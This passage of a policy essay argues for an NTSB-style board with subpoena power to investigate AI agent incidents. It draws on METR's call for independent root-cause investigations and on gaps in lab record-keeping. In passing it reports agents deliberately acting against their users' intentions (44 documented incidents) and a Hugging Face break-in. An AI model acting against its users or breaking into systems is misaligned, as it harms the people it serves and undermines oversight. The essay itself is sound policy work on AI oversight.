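All of these arrangements have so far depended on a lab's consent, whereas airlines must submit to an investigation after a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and can subpoena records and testimony. It is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline. It publishes its findings but cannot order anyone to act on them.

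The law that governs the NTSB also addresses some of the labs' worries. People who sue an airline cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives companies less reason to fight an investigation. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. It can also disclose a trade secret to protect public safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. An AI board could treat an agent's chain of thought like a cockpit recording, keeping the full record private and publishing the passages that explain what went wrong.

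METR has called for something similar without the legal force. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to log serious misbehavior by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

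The investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior, read complete records and interview staff. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the misbehavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its researchers spent at OpenAI.

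Under a compulsory system, labs would no longer set the terms of an investigation. An investigator with subpoena power could have followed the evidence past the dates OpenAI set for the August investigation. Current disclosure laws require labs to report some incidents to officials but do not create a board to investigate them.

Some proposals fall between voluntary access and legally compelled access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. They also want a body to accredit auditors and discipline bad ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous releases. Its detailed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply the rules to companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations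 and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic has also promised to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

An agency can refuse a review board's requests even when the board has a legal right of access, as the Energy Department did to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 2026. An AI board would need courts willing to enforce its subpoenas quickly and enough engineers who understand frontier models. Most of those engineers work for the labs or used to.

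Investigators may also lack evidence, because labs decide which records of their agents to keep, whereas regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders. METR found gaps in OpenAI's records, and a lab that expected an investigation might keep fewer. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and a law could require every frontier lab to keep similar records for a fixed period.

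Lawmakers would also have to decide which events trigger an investigation. Air safety has improved partly because investigators study near misses as well as crashes. A board that could act only after a death or an injury would have the same gap as California's reporting law, and could not have investigated the Hugging Face break-in.
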